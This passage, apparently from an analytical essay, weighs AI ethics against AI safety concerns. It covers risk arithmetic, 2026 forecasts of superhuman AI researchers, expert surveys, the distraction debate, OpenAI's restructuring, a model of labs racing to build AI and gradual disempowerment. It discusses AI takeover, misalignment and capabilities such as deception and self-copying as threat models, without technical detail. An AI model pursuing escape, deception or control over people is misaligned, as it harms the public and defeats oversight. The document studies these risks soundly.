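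The date also matters because the 8 billion in the formula are the people alive when the catastrophe happens. Nearly all of them are alive today if it happens in 2030, but if it happens in 2110, nearly all have yet to be born, and an argument designed to leave out future generations then depends on them. Safety researchers can therefore do without longtermism only if the danger is fairly close.

Some of what the ethics tradition cares about does not fit into this sum. Most present harms are not deaths, so someone has to decide how many wrongful arrests or ruined careers are as bad as one death. And people whom a company has wronged have a claim against it, however else the company could spend the money. A court orders an employer to pay unpaid wages without considering whether a research institute could make better use of them. The arithmetic is useful for a foundation or a researcher free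 to choose what to work on, but much less useful for deciding what OpenAI owed the workers in Nairobi. OpenAI could have paid that amount without giving up any safety research.

### The objection that nobody knows the odds

AI ethics researchers usually reply that the probability *p* is made up, because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. They add that almost any invented probability looks like an emergency when multiplied by 8 billion people.

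In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives the best answer to the argument, made in a 2023 *Nature* editorial, that people should stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had damaged the seals in its booster rockets. The engineers who made the seals had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch even though nobody had run large statistical trials.

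Price is right that declining to estimate a risk is not neutral, because a lab that keeps training is acting as though the risk were low. But his principle covers only when to take a danger seriously, not how much to give up to prevent it. A one-in-a-thousand risk would easily justify a research programme. Whether it would justify halting an industry depends on what would be lost and whether the halt would work.

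The comparison with *Challenger* is also generous to AI researchers, as Price partly admits. The engineers could point to a particular part and temperature, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about whether the danger exists. Price considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, and he answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. That is true, but the critics think those probabilities are baseless.

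The obligation to investigate the danger remains, and it applies to more than machines with bad goals. If AI could help a government or a company seize power permanently, that would also be a catastrophe, and ethics researchers who warned of it would deserve the same hearing, even if they couldn't reliably estimate its probability.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Estimates of when the danger would arrive had changed greatly by late 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly estimates when AI will take over the work of building AI. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading lab would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop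 using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless the companies deliberately slowed down a great deal. A lab would then rather have AI researchers and no people than the best human team in the world and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only an even chance of such an AI researcher before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI would beat top experts at virtually every task.

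Their main reason was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR spent 11 weeks reading internal data and interviewing staff. It found that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had been rising by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since then, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

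That figure is shaky. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With the same 80%, AI's contribution would range from almost nothing (1.08 times) to very large (2.5 times). METR acknowledged that the 80% was a guess, but its public report omits the evidence for another important claim, that faster growth in computing power cannot explain the change.

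Lifland and colleagues also admit that their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4%. They tried several simpler methods, mostly extending recent trends, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. At least two of these methods use figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmation.

Sceptics would be unwise to dismiss the forecast just because it sounds extreme. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored earlier predictions against 18 months of actual progress. The general public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18. In 2023 Gebru and colleagues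 complained of language that inflates what AI can do, but Todd's results suggest that underestimating it has been the more common mistake. However, Todd scored predictions about what AI would be able to do, and nobody can yet score a prediction that it will escape human control.

If the November forecast is even roughly right, much of the old quarrel over present and future harm disappears. Almost everyone who would be at risk is alive now, and nobody can leave the work to a better-informed generation, so *u* is close to 100%. A system that does AI research better than people might still do what people tell it, and its early arrival would not in itself make a bad goal more likely. But researchers would have less time to find and fix a bad goal, so a research project could achieve less, which is a reason for seeking more time. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed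 by an international agreement, which is close to what the 2023 signatories wanted.

The remaining disagreement is about whether such systems are coming and whether anyone could control them. An ethics researcher can still reject the safety case, but only by arguing that the forecast is wrong or that the machines would be controllable. Calling the danger remote is no longer enough. If the forecast is right, the ethics tradition's own concerns are at least as urgent. An AI that could do all white-collar work by 2028 would raise the questions of who owns it and who has lost a job to it on a scale that nobody writing in 2021 had to consider.

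### How 272 experts rank the risks

Most of these forecasts come from people who already worry about AI. A broader panel gave less clear-cut results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. From a list of 24 risks, the experts rated those they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this twice, once assuming that everyone carries on as before and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions.

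| Five most severe risks | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe as things stand | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The experts rated the concentration of power and dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-copying, almost equally severe. The first is close to the core of the political-economy account and the second is a typical safety concern, so the ranking doesn't vindicate either tradition. The margins of error also overlap so much that the order of the five means very little. The experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe as things stand. With precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental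 harm and the combination of inequality and unemployment, which are both mostly ethics subjects.

When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most, even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Power centralization came second with 23.5%.

These percentages are unsuitable values for *p* in the arithmetic above. A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which the stock market can lose in an ordinary bad week if falling share prices count. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel may also overestimate the risks, because worried people are more likely to answer a survey about AI risk and the experts rated only risks in their own areas. Only 34 claimed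 expertise in environmental harm.

The study also doesn't assess what anyone could do about each risk, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. It ranks the risks by size, but setting priorities also requires estimating how much a given effort would reduce them. The study does show broad agreement on a point that Gebru and colleagues made in 2023. The experts judged users and the public the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and put most of the responsibility on governments and the companies that build general-purpose models.

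### Does talk of extinction distract?

The distraction argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from harms happening now. This is an empirical claim that someone could in principle test.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tried to state as clearly as possible the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the dispute. In the paper's version of the argument, this talk distracts from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation, it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist.

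For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Technology executives were powerful long before they mentioned extinction. As for legislation, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

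This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that fear of extinction has displaced every other concern. But we can't tell from a handful of laws how many others legislators would have passed if they had spent their time differently. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that online searches for AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations in the field had kept their funding. This evidence has the same problem, because ChatGPT made people more interested in everything to do with AI, and ethics could still have grown less than it would have without the warnings.

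An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who sees a warning. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various harms.

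Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause those harms rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points on the same scale, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

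In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study found a small, insignificant difference in the opposite direction. The fairest interpretation is that reading five headlines about extinction does not reliably reduce concern about present harm. The article's title is blunter, but in a comment for the University of Zurich, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

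A bigger limitation is that participants could rate every danger ten out of ten without giving anything up, while a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and offered some a petition to sign, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The study also can't show how years of coverage affect a government, or whether a funder who reads about extinction cancels a grant for auditing welfare software.

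Public opinion is also weaker evidence in this dispute than it seems, because warning about extinction may be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting mobilisation. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern more. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

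The Future of Life Institute's later campaigns fit that advice. Seven months after the pause letter, it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation, calling for laws against both present harms and emerging threats. In March 2026 it promoted a declaration warning that AI could concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. That warning would have fitted in the 2023 reply.

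*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are generally false. That seems reasonable for public concern, and perhaps for private donations, since a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might otherwise have given it to work on pandemics rather than labour rights. But it is a bad assumption for anything in fixed supply, such as a parliamentary committee's sitting days or a new regulator's staff. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some such trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from a training set might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

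To settle the matter, someone would have to track how particular funders, agencies and legislatures changed their use of money and time after they took up existential risk, and compare them with similar bodies that never did. None of these studies does that, so the distraction argument is unproven for budgets and legislation, and it is probably wrong about the public.

### The argument's return, and warnings as advertising

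Surveys had given the argument only weak support, but critics made it again in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Gebru made it in *WIRED* and Lennard in *The Intercept*, while Seymour made the related claim in *Jacobin* that the warnings work as sales pitches.

The reasoning behind the sales claim is that an executive who says a product might end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful, and an investor may care mainly about its power. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Gebru's remark about the two labs' planned stock-market listings rests on the same reasoning.

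Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. Many of the people giving the warnings also have nothing to sell, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. Companies can also have a commercial interest in playing down those dangers. No leader of Meta signed the extinction statement, and Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention, which is more or less the distraction argument. A commercial motive would be as much a reason to discount his reassurance as Altman's warning.

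Some signatories had a commercial interest in AI. Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company a few months later, which is a fair reason to doubt his sincerity, but not Bengio's. A warning can also raise a company's share price even if it is sincere and accurate.

The sales claim is most convincing when it distinguishes general warnings about future AI, which commit a company to nothing, from specific warnings about a current product, which can delay a launch. In 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to American regulators that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this complaint as evidence that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But it fits at least as well with a company that is comfortable discussing extinction in the abstract and very uncomfortable when an employee describes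 a particular fault to a regulator. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, which did not require them to do anything, but none of their companies agreed to the pause.

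## OpenAI's move from nonprofit control to a profit-seeking company

OpenAI's directors could have ordered the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and no investor had the right to overrule them. They ran a charity that controlled the company, and their legal duty was to the charity's mission. By the end of 2025, the charity owned 26% of a company that could raise money in much the same way as its rivals. The change provides a rough test of whether a frontier lab takes risks because of its owners or its competitors.

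### From donations to capped profits

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that the technology could belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". That December they and others founded OpenAI, promising research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which collects many of these early statements, reports that OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit. Musk contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

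By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. They set up a company that could take investors' money but remained under the charity's control. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above the cap would go to the charity. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its charter came before their own financial stakes. Directors who held a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The charter also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safer project and help it instead, a commitment Dario Amodei had tried to protect from a Microsoft veto.

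The cap on investors' returns hardly reduced the pressure on the company to make ordinary profits. An investor whose stake had grown tenfold would still want it to double as much as any other shareholder would, and would lose that incentive only once the stake had grown a hundredfold. The cap mainly determined who would receive any returns beyond that point.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the charity's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced Altman's return, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

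The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from a group of California charities, says the departing directors had raised concerns about public safety and accuses Microsoft of pushing for a more investor-friendly board. But a law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about safety or the pace of development. The new board had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the old board's own announcement was also about candour, so the episode is poor evidence that the directors were trying to stop a dangerous product.

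The crisis is much better evidence of how little power the directors' legal control gave them. They had the legal right to fire the chief executive, but had to reverse the decision within a week. Many employees held claims on future profits that would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed, and another employer was ready to hire them. Ownership and competition both strengthened the employees' threat to leave, so the crisis can't show which mattered more.

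### Two campaigns against the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The new corporation would run the whole business, while the charity would receive shares and spend money on health care, education and science. OpenAI told a court that its competitors could all offer ordinary shares, and that recent investors had insisted on the right to their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

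The California charities, whose group later took the name EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2025. They argued that OpenAI's assets belonged to a charitable trust, and their main precedent came from health insurance. When Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit company in 1993, the state pressed it to fund two new foundations with stock and cash worth over $3 billion. One of them, the California Endowment, signed the letter about OpenAI, as did the California Wellness Foundation, which was created through another insurer's conversion to for-profit status.

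Not For Private Gain published its open letter that April. Its argument starts from OpenAI's expectation that it will build AGI, which the company says could cause "grievous harm" if misaligned. The signatories compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

The two groups' practical demands overlapped a great deal. Both wanted the attorney general to investigate and to stop the plan as it stood, and both wanted directors independent of investors. They relied on the same California Supreme Court case, which requires a charity to use donations for the purpose for which people gave them. Their subjects overlapped too. The coalition's April petition, quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, accused OpenAI of subverting a mission "to advance safe artificial intelligence",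 while Not For Private Gain complained that lifting the profit caps might transfer a huge amount of wealth from humanity to shareholders.

The coalition and the open letter's signatories differed over how far a fair price would solve the problem. By the health-insurance precedent, it would have been mostly solved if OpenAI had paid full market value for the charity's control, as long as the resulting foundation was independent. Not For Private Gain argued that no price could be enough, because money could not buy back the same influence over how OpenAI built AGI. If the charity had instead kept complete control but received far too few shares, the signatories would have got most of what they wanted, while the coalition's main complaint would have remained.

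Support for the campaigns didn't divide neatly between ethics and safety researchers. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, signed the open letter, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. In August 2025 the letter's lead writers worked with EyesOnOpenAI and a watchdog called the Midas Project to organise an appeal for transparency. More than 100 people and groups signed it, according to Encode (2025). They could all agree that OpenAI's management should not decide the matter alone, even if they had different views of what made the company dangerous.

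### What the attorneys general allowed

OpenAI partly gave way in May 2025, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on October 28, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for not objecting. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the first plan and the final structure.

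| | 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mission comes before profit** | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| **Charity's control** | Over management | None | Appoints directors and can halt a release on safety grounds |
| **Charity's stake** | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
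| **Charity governs AGI** | Yes | No | No |
| **Promise to stop and help a safer project** | Yes | Not by default | Yes |

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), Microsoft's stake was slightly larger at 27%, which left 47% for employees and other investors. But only the Foundation appoints the company's directors. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in a year.

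The strongest concession is the power of the Foundation's safety and security committee to stop a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. In such decisions, directors may consider only the mission. But all but one of them initially sat on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, which weakens this safeguard because the same people were supposed to set aside shareholders' interests in safety decisions and consider them in all others. The promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead is also missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, where Not For Private Gain says it would need to appear to bind the company legally.

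The Foundation's right to more shares also creates an odd incentive, because it depends on OpenAI's shares rising at least tenfold in value within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will bias the safety committee towards speed. The old structure would also have made the charity rich if OpenAI succeeded on a huge scale, but it had no deadline.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control". Public Citizen replied in *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* that in practice the nonprofit was at the company's "beck and call". According to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, EyesOnOpenAI praised Bonta for listening but still objected to the lack of independence and to how OpenAI had valued the assets.

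### The position at the end of 2026

Musk had sued to undo the conversion and remove Altman. After three weeks of testimony in the spring of 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had filed too late, and on May 18 the judge accepted its verdict. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, gives its valuation as $852 billion and quotes the company as saying it had not decided on timing. EyesOnOpenAI had already asked Bonta to reopen the deal. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from May, cites evidence from Musk's trial, including text messages that the coalition believes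 raise the question of whether Microsoft hand-picked the board. The coalition wanted an independent valuation before any listing.

The Foundation had become extremely rich on paper. At the end of 2025 its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held. (Most of the wealth was in shares of an unlisted company, so it could not simply have spent it.)

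The attorneys general had required a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which is critical of the company. Two of the 11 directors then sat only on the Foundation's board. In November, California sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face, so the state evidently did not think the 2025 agreement had ended its oversight.

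### Why two firms that prefer caution may both rush

AI safety researchers have their own economic explanation of the pressure on companies, and it doesn't depend on investors being greedy. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. A team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, but its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. How many precautions a team skips depends partly on its "enmity", which is how much worse it considers a rival's safe success than its own.

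A version with two equally capable firms shows the mechanism. Suppose a careful firm's AI is safe 95% of the time and a rushed firm's is safe 80% of the time. A firm that rushes always beats one that doesn't, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each firm scores 100 points for winning safely, 40 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. These numbers are invented. If both firms are careful, each expects 66.5 points, which is 95% of the average of 100 and 40.

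| Expected points (A, B) | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 66.5, 66.5 | 32, 80 |
| **A rushes** | 80, 32 | 56, 56 |

A gets more by rushing, whether B is careful (80 against 66.5) or rushes (56 against 32). The same is true for B, so both rush and get 56 each, although both would prefer the 66.5 they would get if both were careful. The risk of disaster also rises from 5% to 20%. Neither firm has misunderstood anything, and neither can fix the problem by being more careful alone.

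In the original model caution is a sliding scale from 0 to 1, and the winner's level of caution is also the chance that its AI is safe. When no team knows how capable any team is, each of them chooses a level of

μ / (*n* × *e*)

or 1 if that is lower. Here *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and μ is how much capability matters in the race compared with cutting precautions. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.6, two teams would each choose 0.83 and five would choose 0.33. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. That is awkward for anyone who assumes that openness between labs must make them safer, though it is no objection to the 2025 campaigners, who wanted OpenAI to be open about its governance.

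The model's biggest assumption is that the race ends when one team wins. By mid-2026, an analyst quoted by O'Brien thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, as happens in an ordinary market. If a firm in second place loses some customers rather than everything, it has less reason to take risks. The model also gives the public no decisions to make, although the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster.

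### Pressure from investors without a rival

In the political-economy view, the pressure comes from investors' claims on returns, and it can affect even a lab with no competitors. Suppose the only lab in the world can release a model now and earn $100 billion, with a 20% chance of an accident that eliminates the profit and causes $1 trillion in damage to other people. A year of testing would cut that chance to 5%. Investors who demand a 25% annual return value $100 billion next year at $80 billion today.

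Releasing now is worth 80% of $100 billion, or $80 billion, to the investors. Waiting is worth 95% of $80 billion, or $76 billion. So the lab releases now, which gains the investors $4 billion but raises the expected damage to everyone else by $150 billion. More patient investors, who would accept a return of 10% a year, would value waiting at about $86 billion and would choose the tests. A charity that counted the damage to other people would wait even if its donors were impatient.

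The two explanations therefore disagree about what would happen if somebody changed one thing and left the other alone.

| Change | Prediction from the race | Prediction from investors' claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Charities own every lab, but the labs still compete** | They still rush if each strongly prefers to win | They slow down |
| **One lab has no rivals, but still has investors** | It slows down | It still rushes |

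Ownership does matter in the race if it changes how much a lab minds losing. Suppose two charities each score a rival's safe success at 80 points instead of 40. If both are careful, each gets 85.5, and rushing would now give only 80, so both can stay careful as long as each trusts the other. But it doesn't help if only one lab becomes a charity, because its ordinary rival rushes whatever the charity does. The charity would then rush too, since it gets 72 points by rushing and 64 by being careful.

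That is close to OpenAI's history. Altman wanted to beat Google before OpenAI had any investors, and its 2018 charter said it had to be at "the cutting edge" to have any influence, so investors' claims cannot have started that race. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) blamed "intense competition from for-profit companies" for its changes in structure. A company asking permission to restructure would prefer this explanation, but the game shows why it isn't absurd.

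Investors' behaviour is strong evidence on the other side. They made their funding conditional on a simpler capital structure, which they had little reason to do if the profit caps cost them nothing. Not For Private Gain's open letter also lists lapses from when the charity still had full control, including safety tests that OpenAI reportedly rushed to meet a launch date and a broken promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power. Opponents of the restructuring drew these examples from press reports. If the reports are accurate, a nonprofit board was not enough to keep OpenAI cautious. But OpenAI had both investors and rivals at the time, so the lapses don't show which source of pressure was responsible.

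The 2025 deal comes closest to the first row of the table, because the charity's powers changed while the competition continued. But the change was weak, applied to only one lab, and left mostly the same directors on both boards, so nobody should have expected it to produce much caution under either theory. The second row is untested, because OpenAI has always had a serious rival.

Judging by the record, competition and pressure from investors seem to reinforce each other. OpenAI needed large models to compete and outside capital to build them, and investors compared its terms with its rivals'. A rule that applied to every lab would relieve more of this pressure than a better governance structure at one lab. But a lab with impatient investors would still have a reason to evade the rule, so someone would need the power to enforce it.

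### Is a corporation a misaligned optimizer?

Some writers think the two accounts describe the same thing. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence that destroys everything in pursuit of one goal, they are picturing their own companies. On this view, a corporation optimizes for profit as a proxy for what people want. The proxy is reasonably good when customers can judge a product and nobody else gets hurt, and bad otherwise. Corporations also show something like instrumental convergence, since almost any business does better with more money, more influence over lawmakers and fewer people able to shut it down.

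OpenAI's old structure fits the comparison surprisingly well. Its founders had installed rough equivalents of several AI safety measures: a limit on reward, in the form of a cap on investors' profits; a condition under which the company should stop; and an off switch, held by a board that did not profit from the company. The board used its power in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was reinstated and the company was running as before within a week. OpenAI removed the profit cap two years later.

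One weakness in the comparison is that the switch failed because hundreds of people made a choice, some for money, some out of loyalty and some presumably because the board explained itself so badly. A corporation consists of people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and its goals are partly set by law. The attorneys general changed the goals of OpenAI's directors by having a clause written into a certificate, and nobody can change a trained model's goals that way. Corporations also make decisions at roughly human speed, and governments have broken up some very powerful ones.

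So the claim is useful as a warning about proxies, but it supports less than people on either side want it to. Societies have lived with corporations for centuries, but that is poor evidence that they could control a much faster and more capable optimizer. The damage that corporations do also doesn't prove that a trained model will have a bad goal, because the model's goal depends on its training.

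### Work that joins the two accounts

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy built around endless growth will produce AI that serves growth at people's expense. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, whose members think rich countries should aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of a larger GDP. They propose turning the core AI labs into nonprofits, or putting AI development under an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

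Their most interesting technical idea is satisficing, which means looking for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible. It would have helped the hospital program, which never achieved an average benefit above about 7.6 by picking the highest-rated plan. In every 1,000 plans, 111 ordinary ones and the harmful painkiller plan are rated 8 or more. If the program stopped at the first of these it found, it would pick the painkiller plan less than 1% of the time and achieve an average benefit of 8.0. But somebody has to know what rating is good enough, because if the hospital required a rating above 9, only the painkiller plan would pass.

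O'Neill and colleagues are less convincing on how the economy shapes what an AI pursues. They write that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth, but a model learns from the scores its developers use, and no lab uses GDP as a score for training chatbots. The economy affects which scores a lab chooses and how strongly it optimizes for them, as with thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI. They propose democratic and not-for-profit ownership as a remedy for the arms race, but if it covers only some labs, a satisficing lab may lose to one that optimizes, as in the two-firm game. An international institution would avoid that problem, provided the major powers joined it.

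In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the ethics and safety accounts by describing an accumulative route to catastrophe, alongside the sudden takeover that safety researchers usually have in mind. Manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs weaken a society's ability to recover until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Ethics researchers already study these harms, so if the argument is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and part of the quarrel over priorities rests on a mistake. The argument is hard to test because societies also repair themselves, and nobody has measured whether AI's harms are accumulating faster than people fix them.

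*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover or a machine that wants power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can neglect human interests without harming themselves. The effects also spread, because companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and each step was a sensible response to competition.

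This safety argument depends largely on ownership, and it goes beyond the optimizer account because solving the technical problem would not be enough. Its weak point is the assumption that people will fail to use political power while they still have it. Oil states provide some support, since governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway has remained a democracy and put its oil money into a public fund. It had strong institutions before it found oil, which is a reason to settle early who controls the labs.

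OpenAI's crisis in 2023 is a small example of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The staff defeated the board by threatening to quit, which worked because OpenAI could not operate without them. If AI systems did most of the staff's work, a future board could ignore such a threat, and a future chief executive could ignore employees who refused to release something dangerous.

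## Military use of AI models and whether technology is neutral

Google's staff used their leverage in 2018 to end a military contract, whereas OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to bring back a chief executive.

### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to find people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. Google answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. In June it said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It dropped both prohibitions in February 2025.

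The protesters thought Google should not be in the business of war at all, however accurate the software was and whatever the contract allowed. Other contractors took over the work, so the military still got what it wanted, but the episode damaged Google's standing as a supplier for years. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) quotes a March 2026 *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out in 2018.

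### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

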